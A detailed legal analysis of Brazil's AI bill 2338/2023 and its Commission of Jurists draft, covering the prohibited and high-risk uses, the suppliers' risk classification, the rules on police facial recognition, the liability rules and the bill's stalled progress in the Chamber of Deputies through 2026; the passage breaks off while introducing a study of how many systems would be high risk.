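# Excessive-risk and high-risk AI in the draft law of Brazil's Commission of Jurists

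## What is the jurists' draft, and how does it sort AI systems by risk?

Brazil has no general law on artificial intelligence. The proposal closest to becoming one is Bill 2338/2023. The Senate approved it in December 2024, and it still awaits a vote in the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house of Congress. The bill's original text came from a Commission of Jurists, a group of 18 legal experts whom the president of the Senate appointed in February 2022.

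The jurists' draft sorts AI systems mainly by what people use them for. It prohibits a few uses, which it calls "excessive risk". It allows fourteen "high risk" purposes if suppliers and users take on extra duties. Everything else falls under lighter general rules. The developer of a system classifies it first, and a public authority can later overrule that classification.

### How the commission worked

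Three AI bills were before Congress in early 2022 (5.051/2019, 21/2020 and 872/2021), and the commission had to write one text to replace them. Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a judge of the Superior Court of Justice, chaired the commission. Laura Schertel Mendes, a law professor at the University of Brasília, was its rapporteur, the member responsible for the report and the draft.

The commission describes its method in its final report, Senado Federal's *Relatório Final* (2022). More than fifty speakers from government, business, universities and civil society spoke on twelve public panels over four days in April and May 2022. An international seminar followed in June, with European Commission officials among the guests. The commission also received 102 written submissions, and the Senate's research staff prepared a study of AI regulators in 31 countries. Five subgroups then wrote the draft.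 Bruno Bioni coordinated the subgroup on risk categories and impact assessment. The full commission approved the report unanimously on 1 December 2022 and delivered it on 6 December.

Much of the discussion at the hearings was about the weaknesses of Bill 21/2020. Raquel Lima Saraiva, of the Recife research institute IP.rec, pointed out that it contained no sanctions. Most speakers who addressed the form of the law wanted concrete obligations rather than another statement of principles, though a minority, including the lawyer Ana Paula Bialer, preferred principles alone. There was little dispute about grading rules by risk, but Tainá Junquilho, a law professor, noted that the bill tied state intervention to the level of risk without saying who would determine that level.

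In May 2023 Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, introduced the draft as a bill, *Projeto de Lei N° 2338, de 2023* (Pacheco, 2023). He left the chapter on risk almost unaltered, changing only punctuation, numbering and a few small words. One change that could matter is in the criteria for adding new uses to the lists, where the jurists' "material and moral" harm became "material or moral", so a high potential for either kind is enough.

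### Rights, risk grades and governance duties

The draft has three main pillars: rights for people affected by AI systems, a grading of those systems by risk, and governance duties for those who build and use them. In the letter accompanying the draft, the jurists say they aim to reconcile a risk-based approach with a rights-based one. Some speakers had asked for this. José Renato Laranjeira, of the policy group LAPIN, for example, proposed a law that would cover every system in full, but with obligations of differing weight.

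The draft sets out people's rights first, and these do not depend on a system's risk grade. Anyone affected by an AI system has the right to know beforehand that they are dealing with one. They can also ask for an explanation of its decision, which must be given within fifteen days, or thirty in complex cases, and they have rights to privacy and non-discrimination. If a decision has relevant legal effects or significantly affects the person's interests, they have stronger rights to contest it and ask for human review, even if the system is not on the high-risk list.

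Article 12, which is outside the chapter on risk, also forbids the use of any system that may lead to direct, indirect, unlawful or abusive discrimination. A supplier who read only that chapter would miss this prohibition.

Governance duties depend more closely on the risk grade. Article 19 requires every supplier and operator to meet basic duties of transparency towards the people who interact with the system, data management to prevent discriminatory bias, and information security from design onwards. More duties apply to high-risk systems.

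### Article 13, step by step

The classification procedure uses three terms defined in Article 4. A *supplier* (fornecedor) is a person, company or public body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, to market it or use it in a service under its own name or brand, free or paid. An *operator* (operador) uses a system in its own name or for its own benefit, unless the use is personal and non-professional. A hospital that licenses diagnostic software is an operator and the firm that wrote the software is the supplier, while a bank that builds its own credit model is both. The *competent authority* is the federal body that would implement and enforce the law, and Article 32 lets the executive choose it.

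Article 13 requires the supplier to carry out a *preliminary assessment* to classify a system's degree of risk before it goes on the market or into service. No system is exempt, even if the firm is small or the use is trivial, although Article 32 lets the authority set different conditions for small companies and startups. Usually, the supplier compares the intended use with the prohibited uses in Article 14 and the fourteen purposes in Article 17. Software that ranks job applicants is high risk because it matches the entry on recruitment, while a program that recommends films matches no entry in either article.

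General-purpose systems fit this procedure less well because they have no single use to look up. Their suppliers must include "the purposes or applications indicated" in the assessment and check them against Article 17. Article 4 does not define "general purpose", and Article 13 does not specify who indicates the purposes, though the natural reading is that the supplier does. If so, a firm that offers a language model for drafting letters has to assess only that use, even though some customers may use the model to sift job applications.

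When the supplier classes the system as high risk, Article 22 requires an *algorithmic impact assessment*, a fuller study of risks, benefits and safeguards, and the authority must receive both this and the initial assessment. When the supplier decides that the system is not high risk, it must document the initial assessment so that it can answer for it later, but it does not have to send that record to anyone. The authority is therefore not automatically notified of systems that suppliers have judged not to be high risk, including any they have mistakenly classified in a way that spares them the heavier rules.

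Public bodies are treated more strictly. Article 21 requires them to publish the preliminary assessments of the systems they develop, deploy or use, whatever the risk grade. (The drafting is untidy here. The opening words of Article 21 confine it to high-risk systems, and its sixth item then extends publication to all of them.)

The authority may later order a reclassification, after notifying the supplier, and may demand an impact assessment to help an investigation already under way. If it concludes that the system is high risk, the impact assessment and the other high-risk duties become compulsory. A supplier whose preliminary assessment was fraudulent, incomplete or untrue also faces penalties. Those in Article 36 of Pacheco's bill include suspension of the system and fines of up to 50 million reais per infraction, capped for companies at 2% of their group's turnover in Brazil.

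Under the draft, an AI system is prohibited, high risk, or neither. The draft does not name the last group or divide it into "limited" and "minimal" risk. The rights of affected people, the basic governance duties and the obligation to keep a record still apply to these systems, and if one causes harm, the law presumes that whoever caused the damage was at fault. Continuous remote biometric identification by the police, such as live facial recognition in the street, is harder to classify because the draft places it beside the prohibited uses but would permit it under strict conditions.

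### Is it enough to check a list?

At the meeting of 1 December 2022, Mendes described classification as simple because the supplier only has to check a list. She was right about much of the list. A company knows whether its product scores consumers' credit or dispatches ambulances, so it can find the matching entry without assessing the risk itself. A fixed list also gives a small firm more certainty than an open standard such as "significant risk to fundamental rights" would.

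Other entries need interpretation. Article 17 covers systems that decide on access to private and public services "considered essential", without naming the services. Autonomous vehicles count as high-risk only when their use can endanger people's physical integrity. The prohibitions are even harder to interpret. The draft bans social scoring, in which public authorities rate people to decide their access to goods, services and policies, only where the scoring is "illegitimate or disproportionate", and lawyers litigate whether a scheme is disproportionate.

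The wording of Article 13 also causes difficulty, because it requires the supplier's record to take account of "the criteria" in the chapter on risk. The only risk criteria in that chapter are the nine in Article 18, which include scale and harm that is hard to reverse, and which are meant to guide the authority when it updates the lists. If the supplier must weigh them too, it has to do much more than check a list. Mendes's reading fits Article 17 better, because that article defines high risk by purpose, but a cautious company lawyer would probably want the record to cover all nine criteria.

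The hearings took place before Article 13 was written, but speakers did argue about the choices behind it. Maria Cecília Oliveira Gomes, of the Data Privacy Brasil school, warned against "checklist compliance", in which a firm aims to conform to the rule and not necessarily to prevent harm to anyone's rights. This is close to a direct objection to the procedure as Mendes later described it. The draft partly meets the objection by requiring a real study of impacts, but only after the supplier has classified the system as high-risk.

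Others wanted someone other than the supplier to grade risk. Junquilho proposed a body with members from several sectors, modelled on the committee that steers Brazil's internet policy. João Paulo Cândia Veiga, of the University of São Paulo, suggested a forum in which companies and authorities would work out the risk categories together. Rodolfo Avelino, of the business school Insper, went furthest, arguing that a system should enter production only after it had passed an evaluation and been approved. Jamila Venturini, of the digital rights group Derechos Digitales, wanted systems kept off the market until there were concrete guarantees that they were safe, tested and stable.

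Like these proposals, the draft requires an assessment before release, but it does not adopt the outside check. A practical argument for leaving it out was that advance approval would need a regulator able to examine every AI system in the country, and no such regulator existed. Virgílio Almeida, a computer scientist at the Federal University of Minas Gerais, told the commission that a new agency would be very difficult to staff because competition for qualified people in the field is so strong. But he also argued that companies that stand to profit from these products should not simply regulate themselves.

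Industry representatives objected from the other side. Sergio Paulo Gallindo, who headed the technology association Brasscom, thought it unreasonable to define high and low risk rigidly, because risk changes as the technology develops. He wanted regulation to come as late as possible, after problems had appeared. Andriei Gutierrez, of the digital economy chamber camara-e.net, accepted regulation by risk but also wanted it applied after the event. The authority's power to update the lists partly addresses Gallindo's objection to rigidity, but nothing in Article 13 delays regulation until problems appear.

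The objection about self-interest seems the most serious of these. A high-risk label brings more duties, notice to the authority and *strict liability*, a duty to pay for harm even where nobody proves fault. A supplier with a borderline product therefore has good reasons to decide that it falls outside the list. Fines for false assessments discourage this, but only to the extent that the authority finds the false ones. The public database that the jurists planned would not help the authority much, because it would hold impact assessments, which exist mainly for systems already classed as high risk. Complaints may help more. People who use their rights to information and explanation could discover that a supposedly ordinary system is used for decisions on the list, and the authority can hear petitions against operators who leave complaints unresolved.

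Article 13 also leaves a gap when an operator puts a system to a new use. The supplier classifies the system before release, but Article 17 defines high risk by the purpose for which a system is used. If an employer starts ranking job candidates with an ordinary text-analysis tool, that use is on the high-risk list. The supplier's assessment was still honest, and Article 13 doesn't require the employer to make a new one. Article 24 may cover some of these cases, because it requires suppliers and operators to report unexpected risks to people's rights once they learn of them. Otherwise, the authority has to notice the new use and reclassify the system.

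### What became of the preliminary assessment, and of the bill

The version that the Senate approved on 10 December 2024 removed the general duty to carry out a preliminary assessment. Under its Article 12, the successor to Article 13, suppliers and operators *may* assess a system before release, and doing so is good practice that can count in their favour. The assessment stayed compulsory for developers of general-purpose and generative systems. The change spares makers of harmless software the paperwork that critics of the jurists' version fairly complained about. But the maker of a borderline system no longer has to record why it thought the system was outside the list, so an authority that investigates later may have no record to check.

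The bill then went to the Chamber of Deputies, where it has stayed. On 9 June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, put off a vote. He said the Chamber was still working on its text and that progress depended on talks with the Senate (Lins, 2026, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*). Under Brazilian procedure a bill that the second house amends goes back to the first, so a prior agreement would avoid a round of conflict. Aguinaldo Ribeiro, the deputy in charge of the Chamber's version, had not finished his report, according to Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana*. By mid-July the vote had been postponed until after the year's elections (Startupi, 2026, *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal*).

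Senado Notícias reported on 1 October, in *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026), that the bill was still under discussion in the Chamber, with 37 other proposals attached to it. After the elections, on 23 November, the columnist Matheus Leitão described the bill as stalled in *Após agro, Bíblia e bala, Congresso ganha a bancada das big techs* (2026). He blamed a group of deputies aligned with the large technology companies, who he said were holding up both this bill and another on competition in digital markets. The Chamber has since passed the competition bill, a vote that Motta welcomed on 3 December in Câmara dos Deputados' *Motta comemora aprovação do projeto de lei dos mercados digitais*. Leitão expected the companies to delay the AI bill as long as they could and then press for a thinner text that left risk classification and copyright to later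 regulation.

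## Which uses does the draft prohibit, and why those?

Article 14 prohibits three uses of AI: two kinds of system that lead people to harm themselves, and social scoring by the state. According to Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2022), the transcript of the 1 December 2022 meeting, Mendes pointed out that there were only three, and added that many civil society groups and researchers had written to ask for bans. Live facial recognition by the police, the subject of most of the later dispute, comes under Article 15.

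### Manipulation and the exploitation of weakness

The first ban covers systems that use subliminal techniques whose aim or effect is to induce a person to behave in a way harmful or dangerous to their health or safety, or contrary to "the foundations of this Law". Because an effect is enough, a supplier can break the rule without meaning to. A dieting app whose subliminal cues induce users to starve themselves would be illegal even if its designers only wanted people to open it more often.

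The draft does not define "subliminal". Read narrowly, the word means stimuli too brief or faint to perceive, such as an image shown for a few milliseconds. Few commercial products use such stimuli. A broader reading would cover any influence that people don't notice, including a feed that learns when a user is most likely to gamble.

The second ban covers systems that exploit the vulnerabilities of a specific group so as to induce its members to behave in the same harmful ways, even if no hidden technique is used. A talking toy that openly encourages children to try a dangerous stunt would qualify. The draft lists age and disability only as examples of vulnerabilities, so a court could add poverty. Its wording here is "so as to induce", without "aim or effect", which may mean that the supplier has to intend the result.

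Both bans deal with harm that people do to themselves. Neither clearly covers a system that persuades someone to attack a third party, or one that causes only financial loss. If a chatbot pressures pensioners into expensive loans, their health and safety may be unaffected, and the ban would then apply only through the phrase about the law's foundations. Article 2 lists ten foundations, including consumer protection but also free enterprise and innovation, and it is hard to say what inducing someone to act against innovation would mean. The phrase covers harms the bans might otherwise miss, but it makes a rule with severe penalties much less certain.

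Mendes saw little new in these two bans. She compared them to practices that Brazil's Consumer Defence Code already forbids, and said the point was to make the prohibition explicit. The parallel is close. Article 37 of the 1990 Code treats advertising as abusive if it can induce consumers to behave in ways that harm or endanger their health or safety, and Article 39 forbids sellers to take advantage of a customer's weakness or ignorance in view of age or health. The draft's Article 14 protects more people, though, because it applies to any natural person, such as a delivery rider whose shifts are set by software but who is not its consumer.

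### Social scoring by the state

The ban on social scoring by public bodies has more conditions. It applies only if the scoring rates people on their social behaviour or personality, uses a "universal" score, and is "illegitimate or disproportionate".

The ban on scoring applies only to public bodies, so a private rental platform could rate prospective tenants on their social media posts without breaching Article 14, although it might breach other rules. Banks' credit scores are also outside the ban, but the draft treats them as high risk.

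The word "universal" narrows the ban further, because its natural meaning is a single score used across unrelated parts of a person's life. A city that scored families' behaviour solely to allocate places in one housing programme could argue that its score was not universal, however unfair the result.

The last qualifier is the hardest to justify. In the explanatory letter that Senado Federal printed with the draft, the jurists say they prohibit uses in which non-negotiable rights are at stake. They name social scoring as an example, because it damages people's self-determination. But a right is negotiable if the state may override it whenever the scheme is proportionate. The jurists may have wanted to protect ordinary public rankings, such as university entrance lists or queues for surgery, but the ban would not cover those anyway, because they do not rate people's social behaviour or personality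 with a universal score. The qualifier therefore seems mainly to give a government an argument in court.

Article 16 might reduce the uncertainty. It requires the competent authority to "regulate" excessive-risk systems, which is strange because the draft prohibits their use. The most sensible interpretation is that the authority would explain the open-ended terms, including "subliminal" and "universal", and perhaps set procedures for the police uses that Article 15 allows.

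### Article 15: when may the police use live facial recognition?

The jurists gave a different reason for their rule on remote biometric identification, citing the "high dangerousness" that multiple submissions had reported. They wrote in their letter that such systems would therefore depend on a specific federal law. They did not explain in the letter why this danger called for conditions instead of a ban.

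Article 15 applies to public security, and to systems that identify people at a distance, continuously, in spaces open to the public. It permits them only if three conditions are met together:

1. A specific federal law provides for the use.
2. A court has authorised it in connection with an individual criminal prosecution.
3. The purpose is to pursue a crime with a maximum prison sentence of more than two years, to find crime victims or missing people, or to deal with a crime *em flagrante*, roughly a crime in progress.

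The federal law must limit the police to proportionate and strictly necessary measures. It must also require the responsible official to review the system's match before anyone acts against the person identified.

The first condition matters most in practice. If Congress passed the jurists' draft but no law on biometrics, the police would have to stop using these systems when the draft took effect, a year after publication. That would be a large change. O Jacaré's *Estudo aponta riscos de tecnologias de reconhecimento facial* (2025) reports that a study by the Federal Public Defender's Office and the research centre CESeC counted 376 active facial recognition projects, which could monitor nearly 83 million people.

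The two-year threshold is much less demanding. Simple theft carried a maximum sentence of four years when the jurists were writing, so Article 15 would not have limited the technology to crimes as serious as murder or kidnapping.

As drafted, the ground for crimes in progress (*flagrante*) would rarely be usable because it requires a court order. The order must relate to an individual prosecution, so there must be an individual to prosecute, and a street robbery is usually over before anyone could obtain one. Brazilian procedure defines *flagrante* broadly enough to include a suspect whom the police chase straight after the crime, so a duty judge might authorise the cameras while the suspect is on the run. Otherwise the police would need a standing order to scan a place in case a crime occurs there, which would not relate to an individual prosecution.

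Searches for missing people raise a similar problem. Someone with dementia who has wandered away from home is not part of a criminal case, yet Article 15 requires an order connected with one. A judge might overlook this if the search is obviously benign, but the text gives little basis for doing so.

### Shops, stadiums and city halls

Article 15 does not cover private use of facial recognition. A supermarket that scans customers for known shoplifters, or a football club that checks faces at the turnstile, needs neither a federal law nor a court order. The draft treats biometric identification as high risk, so these businesses would still have the duties that apply to high-risk systems. But a shop could continuously identify everyone who entered, which the police could not do in the street outside.

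Under Article 21 §1, federal, state and municipal bodies outside public security may use biometric systems only after issuing a normative act with guarantees for people's rights and protection against discrimination. The article does not require that act to be a statute, so a mayor could probably satisfy it by decree before putting facial recognition into schools.

The same paragraph forbids processing data on race, colour or ethnicity unless a law expressly allows it. This is meant to protect people, but it also means that a city would need such a law to check whether its cameras misidentify black residents more often than white ones, because the check requires recording race.

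### Discriminatory systems and the minimum penalties

Article 12 could still prohibit a system that passes all the tests above. It bans systems that may lead to discrimination, including indirect discrimination, in which an apparently neutral criterion puts a group at a disadvantage. The jurists took their definitions from the Inter-American Convention against Racism, which has the status of a constitutional amendment in Brazil, and in their letter they describe racism as central to the country's structural inequalities. A face-matching system that wrongly flags black people more often would be an obvious candidate for this ban, even if a judge had authorised its use.

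The phrase "may lead to" discrimination, taken literally, would cover a great many systems, so the article allows differences in treatment that have demonstrated, reasonable and legitimate justifications. An insurer that bases drivers' premiums on their accident records might rely on this exception, but it would have to show its reasons.

Article 12's placement in the chapter on rights affects the penalties for breaching it. Under Article 36 §4, violations involving excessive-risk systems carry at least a fine and, for a legal entity, partial or total suspension of its activities, either temporary or permanent. A breach of Article 12 carries only the ordinary range of sanctions, which starts with a warning.

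This minimum is odd in two ways. First, Article 14 forbids "implementation and use", whereas Article 36 §4 punishes "development, supply or use", so a laboratory that builds a prohibited system but never deploys it could be penalised for something that Article 14 does not forbid. Second, only public bodies can violate the scoring ban. Suspending the activities of a ministry that pays social benefits would hurt the people whom the ban protects, so a regulator would presumably suspend only the scoring programme and treat that as a partial suspension.

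### The campaign for a full ban

Brazilian police have used facial recognition since 2014 without a dedicated legal framework, according to Transparência Brasil's *Position on PL 2338/2020 and biometric identification systems (facial recognition)* (2025), a statement by the campaign Get My Face Out of Your Sights and the Rights on the Net Coalition. A researcher from the monitoring project O Panóptico told Brasil de Fato that the general data protection law does not cover public security, because its Article 4 excludes the subject. The coalition partly disagrees, arguing that the law's principles and the rights it grants still apply, and cites a technical note from the national data protection authority.

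In May 2024 the campaign, the coalition and several criminal justice groups asked the Senate for a complete ban on real-time remote identification in public spaces. Their submission, Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2024), argues that the cameras have to scan every passer-by to find one suspect, so limiting the permitted purposes does not protect everyone else who is scanned. It adds that people who know they are being scanned may hesitate to protest or assemble. Biometric Update's *As Brazil debates AI bill, calls for facial recognition bans emerge* reports that two months later the coalition backed the bill as a whole in an open letter but again asked for a ban on police use.

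The groups also cite mistakes. In April 2025, São Paulo police held an 80-year-old man for ten hours after the city's Smart Sampa cameras in a health clinic misidentified him as a wanted rapist. In Sergipe, a system misidentified the same woman twice during one event in 2024. Coalizão Direitos na Rede had earlier described another case there, in which officers escorted a fan out of a packed football stadium, and said that the state discontinued its system after a mistaken arrest.

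These cases show that false matches lead to detentions, but not how often, which would require knowing how many faces were scanned and how many alerts were raised. The 2025 statement says that the errors mainly affect black people and cites studies that found higher error rates for black people and women, but it does not break down Brazilian stops or arrests by race. Even in such a breakdown, a high share of black people among those arrested could come from inaccurate software, but it could also come from the placing of cameras in black neighbourhoods or from a warrant database that already reflects unequal policing, and more accurate software would not fix those two causes.

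Cost is another complaint. The coalition says Bahia has spent 600 million reais on its system since 2019. In both of its submissions, the coalition cites a 2023 CESeC study by Pablo Nunes, Thallita Lima and Thais Cruz, who estimated that the money could have bought 1,500 ambulances. The expense is a good reason to ask what the cameras achieve, but it would not justify a ban if they achieved a lot.

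The argument about scanning everyone does not depend on any of these figures. A perfectly accurate system would still check the identity of every person in the square. Anyone who objects to that would find Article 15 inadequate even if the police followed it exactly.

Supporters of regulated use also object to the lack of specific rules. Ferreira (2025), in a University of Brasília dissertation with a focus on the Federal District, argues that this gap endangers individual rights and makes the state less effective against crime. He proposes a national framework based on transparency, institutional accountability and flexible rules that preserve the operational autonomy of the police. Such flexibility is hard to reconcile with Article 15, under which officers would need a judge's permission for each use. But the argument for allowing some use is easy to see when the police are looking for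 an abducted child, and a full ban would rule that out too.

### What changed in the Senate?

In April 2024, Senator Eduardo Gomes presented a preliminary rewrite that added to the list of prohibited uses. It banned systems that enable or facilitate the production of child sexual abuse material, and systems that assess people's personality or past behaviour to predict whether they will commit a crime. The jurists had permitted that kind of crime prediction as a high-risk use. The rewrite also filled some of the gaps in the first two bans by covering harm to third parties and naming socioeconomic situation as a vulnerability, and it dropped the vague reference to the law's foundations.

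The third addition, autonomous weapons, was more controversial. The April text banned those that do not allow meaningful human control, that have unpredictable or indiscriminate effects, or whose use violates international humanitarian law. It set conditions for the rest. The coalition objected that these conditions amounted to permission. It argued that machines should never decide on life and death, that no other country's AI law regulated such weapons in this way, and that the weapons needed a separate legal instrument. It also pointed out that the text contradicted itself by regulating these weapons while excluding national defence from its scope.

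The April text prohibited real-time biometric identification in public spaces, but with broader exceptions than the jurists' draft. The table compares the two texts.

| | Jurists' draft | April 2024 text |
|---|---|---|
| Specific federal law | Always required | Not required |
| Criminal investigation | Court order; maximum sentence above two years | Prior court order; reasonable suspicion; no other means of proof; minor offences excluded |
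| Victims and missing people | Court order | No court order mentioned; also covers grave and imminent threats to life or safety |
| Crime in progress | Court order; no minimum sentence stated | No court order mentioned; maximum sentence above two years |
| Fugitives and arrest warrants | No separate ground | Permitted |

The test for criminal investigations is stricter than in the jurists' version, and the awkward court order for crimes in progress is gone, which are both improvements. But the exception for arrest warrants matters more, because it would let the police compare every passer-by with a database of wanted people, which is very different from searching for one suspect in one case. Dropping the requirement for a federal law also removes the pause that Article 15 would have imposed.

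The April wording would also have affected private users, because its ban was not limited to public security and its exceptions mostly covered policing and the courts. Read literally, it would have stopped a stadium from identifying fans in real time, which the jurists' draft allowed.

The text that the Senate approved in December 2024 kept crime prediction, child sexual abuse material and autonomous weapons on the prohibited list. It also kept the ban on real-time biometric identification, with exceptions (Article 13, item VII). Transparência Brasil and its allies argue that the exceptions cover every current use of facial recognition in Brazilian policing and criminal prosecution, and that none of the bill's governance rules apply to those uses.

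### The dispute in the Chamber

By contrast, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, the Chamber's rapporteur for the bill, called the Senate's text "too restrictive" in late 2025 and said that limits on facial recognition would affect essential sectors such as public security. In December the campaign and the coalition asked him to reconsider and to write control mechanisms and limits into the bill. They also wanted an impact assessment, independent studies and public consultation before any policy based on the technology. These requests are more modest than the May 2024 call for a complete ban, perhaps because the groups were now trying to prevent a further loosening. Ribeiro was still the rapporteur in August 2026, according to PB Agora's *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital* (2026).

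Meanwhile, the Chamber took up a separate bill on facial recognition, 1828/2023, by the deputy Rodrigo Gambale. The version on its agenda in July 2026 would allow facial recognition cameras in stations, trains, streets and public buildings, according to Câmara dos Deputados' *Câmara pode votar projeto que regulamenta uso de câmeras de reconhecimento facial* (2026). It would forbid mass surveillance and require transparency and data security. Searches for missing people would require a formal request from a relative or a competent authority, last for a fixed period and be open to audit. The bill has since gone to the Senate, which registered it on 1 September and had not yet referred it anywhere, according to Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 1828, de 2023* (2026).

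The July version could become the specific federal law the jurists had in mind, but the Chamber's summary of it mentions neither a court order nor an individual prosecution. Article 15 could not compel Congress to include those conditions even if it were in force, because a later federal statute can override an earlier one. The July version also leaves the central disagreement unresolved. It forbids mass surveillance but permits cameras that identify faces in the street, and campaigners object that such cameras scan everybody.

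## Which uses are high risk, and what follows from the label?

Article 17 of Pacheco's bill lists fourteen purposes. A system used for any of them is high risk, however well it works.

| Field | High-risk purposes |
|---|---|
| Infrastructure and emergencies | Safety devices in critical infrastructure, such as traffic control, water and electricity; dispatching emergency services or setting their priorities |
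| Education and work | Education and vocational training, including admissions and the monitoring of students; recruitment, promotion, dismissal, allocation of tasks and evaluation of workers |
| Essential services and credit | Eligibility for essential public and private services, including welfare; credit ratings and assessments of how much debt a person can carry |
| Health and vehicles | Health applications, including aids to diagnosis and medical procedures; autonomous vehicles that may endanger people's physical integrity |
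| Justice, policing and biometrics | Administration of justice; biometric identification; criminal investigation and public security, especially risk assessments of individuals; police analysis of large datasets on crime; administrative investigations that weigh evidence or predict offences by profiling |
| Migration | Migration management and border control |

### Narrow entries and whole fields

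Some entries on the high-risk list are narrow. At a water company, software that shuts a valve when the pressure rises is high risk, but the billing software is not. The credit entry covers only natural persons, so a model that rates companies falls outside it.

The health entry is the broadest. It covers "applications in the health area", "including" diagnosis, so read literally it applies to a chatbot that books appointments. When Mendes presented the list on 1 December 2022, she said the entry covered systems that help with diagnoses and medical procedures, according to the Senado Federal's transcript. If the jurists meant only those systems, they were wrong to write "including". The education entry has the same structure, so an app that drills pupils in vocabulary may also count as high risk.

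The employment entry is long but more exact. It extends to self-employed people, so it should cover an app that allocates deliveries to riders.

The biometric entry covers identification, but the draft does not define that term. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership (CIPL) is a think tank in the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth, funded by the firm and more than 85 member companies. It distinguishes identification, which compares one person's features with those of many others, from authentication, which checks that someone is who they claim to be. The draft leaves it unclear whether the entry also covers authentication, such as unlocking a phone with your face.

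### How the authority can lengthen the lists

Article 18 lets the competent authority add new uses to the high-risk list, or to the prohibited one, if at least one of nine criteria applies:

1. The system operates on a large scale, judged by the people affected, area, duration and frequency.
2. It could harm the exercise of rights and freedoms or the use of a service.
3. It has a high potential for material or moral harm, or for discrimination.
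4. It affects people from a specific vulnerable group.
5. Its harmful results could be irreversible or hard to reverse.
6. A similar system has already caused material or moral damage.
7. It is hard to understand or audit, and therefore hard to supervise.
8. Its data make people highly identifiable, as genetic and biometric data do.
9. The people affected have reasonable expectations about how it uses their data, especially that it will keep them confidential.

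Before adding a use to the high-risk list, the authority must consult any sector regulator, hold a public consultation and a hearing, and analyse the regulatory impact. These steps make an unexpected addition unlikely, but the criteria exclude very little. For example, any popular film recommender meets the first one. CIPL objected that meeting one criterion should not be enough, and wanted the authority to weigh all the relevant criteria together with the system's benefits.

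Article 18 uses the same criteria for the excessive-risk and high-risk lists, so it gives no guidance on when to ban a use and when to regulate it. In principle the authority could ban a service just because it is large, though a court would probably require a stronger reason.

Mendes told the commission that the high-risk list was not illustrative, because the jurists wanted legal certainty about which uses count. This is compatible with Article 18 if it means that suppliers can rely on the list until the authority formally extends it. But the article provides only for identifying new cases, not for removing existing ones. The authority might soften an over-broad entry such as health through guidance, but only Congress clearly has the power to remove it.

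### The duties

Article 20 requires everyone who supplies or operates a high-risk system to document how it works and the decisions behind its design, and to keep automatic logs that allow later checks on accuracy and discrimination. They must also test its reliability, correct for gaps and prejudice in the data, put together an "inclusive" development team, and make the results explainable. Anyone affected can request enough information to interpret a particular result, within the limits of trade secrecy.

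The same article requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be aware of the tendency to trust a machine too readily. A loan officer with ten seconds to review each automated refusal could hardly do any of this.

Article 20 does not assign these duties to either the supplier or the operator, so the two parties would have to divide them by contract. A clinic that buys software for reading scans, for example, can keep logs and train its doctors, but it can't document design decisions that another company made.

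Article 21 places extra duties on public bodies. Before using a high-risk system, they must hold a public consultation and a hearing, with information on the data, the system's general logic and the test results. They must record who used the system, in which case and why, and give citizens easy access to an explanation and review by an official. If the impact assessment identifies risks that nobody can eliminate or substantially reduce, they must stop using the system. Companies face no equivalent rule, but must record the remaining risk and justify it.

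The algorithmic impact assessment is probably the heaviest duty. A person or team with technical, scientific and legal knowledge and "functional independence" must carry it out (Article 23). They can be the company's own staff unless the authority requires outsiders. Article 24 sets out four stages: preparation, understanding the risk, mitigation and monitoring. The assessors must record the system's benefits and foreseeable risks, the likelihood and severity of harm, the test results and the risk that remains after safeguards. If the harm might be irreversible, they must consider even incomplete or speculative evidence. Article 25 requires periodic updates, with some form of public consultation each time.

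Articles 22 to 26 do not require the supplier to finish this assessment before releasing the system, and the authority does not have to approve it. The Senate text later required the assessment before release, in a passage quoted in Data Privacy Brasil's *Contribuições à Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados* (2025).

Article 26 makes the conclusions public, and Article 43 creates a public database for them. CIPL had doubts about the database, partly because criminals might use its contents to get around fraud-detection systems. That risk is a good reason to withhold technical details, but Article 26 requires publishing only the conclusions, including the system's purpose, safeguards and remaining risk, and it protects trade secrets.

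### A credit score and a film recommendation

Suppose a bank builds a model to score loan applicants, and a streaming service builds one to recommend films. Each firm is both supplier and operator. Article 17 lists the bank's purpose but not the streaming service's, so the bank must carry out an impact assessment and meet the other duties above, while the streaming service has only the basic duties that apply to every system.

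The bank's team must look for bias, and postcodes are an obvious first check. Idec (2024), a consumer association, cites research on Serasa Experian, one of Brazil's main credit bureaus, that found an 83% correlation between scores based on the first three digits of the postcode and where non-white people lived. A model can therefore put black applicants at a disadvantage without using any data on race.

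If the bank's model refuses a teacher a mortgage because of her postcode, she can ask for an explanation, contest the refusal and request human review, whatever the model's risk grade. If she sues, the high-risk label matters because it makes the bank strictly liable under Article 27, even if it tested the model thoroughly. She need only prove her loss and show that the model caused it. Under Article 28, the bank can avoid liability only by showing that it did not supply, use or profit from the system, or that the harm was due solely to the victim, a third party or an external event.

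The streaming service is in a better position. If its recommender puts a violent film on a ten-year-old's profile and the child needs therapy, the draft presumes that the service was at fault. But the service can rebut this by showing that it took proper care, for example in testing its age filters.

In practice the contrast is smaller, because both claimants are consumers. Article 29 keeps consumer claims under the Consumer Defence Code, which already makes companies strictly liable for defective services, so a streaming service could lose even if it had been careful. Unlike the draft, the Code lets a company escape liability by proving that its service had no defect. But Article 29 also leaves the draft's other rules in force, so the teacher could probably rely on whichever set of rules suited her better. The high-risk label matters more for people who are not consumers, such as a job applicant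 rejected by a ranking program.

The two laws also differ when several firms are involved. If the bank had bought its model from a credit bureau, Article 27 would make each firm liable for its share of the harm, whereas under the Code the teacher could claim the full amount from either. Idec wanted strict and joint liability for every AI system, because victims and even judges struggle to find out what went wrong inside one. It also pointed out that the Constitution already makes the state strictly liable for the harm it causes, so a law that let a ministry escape liability by disproving fault would be unconstitutional. Idec was criticising the 2024 rewrite, but the objection also applies to the jurists' Article 27.

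### How many systems would be high risk?

*100 IA*, a study by the technology policy institute ITS Rio, tried to estimate this. The researchers collected 110 AI initiatives in Brazil by contacting different sectors, with help from the industry association ABRIA, and by searching Brazilian periodicals. They compared each initiative with the high-risk list in Senator Eduardo Gomes's text of 7 June 2024. That list had thirteen categories, none of them for credit scoring.

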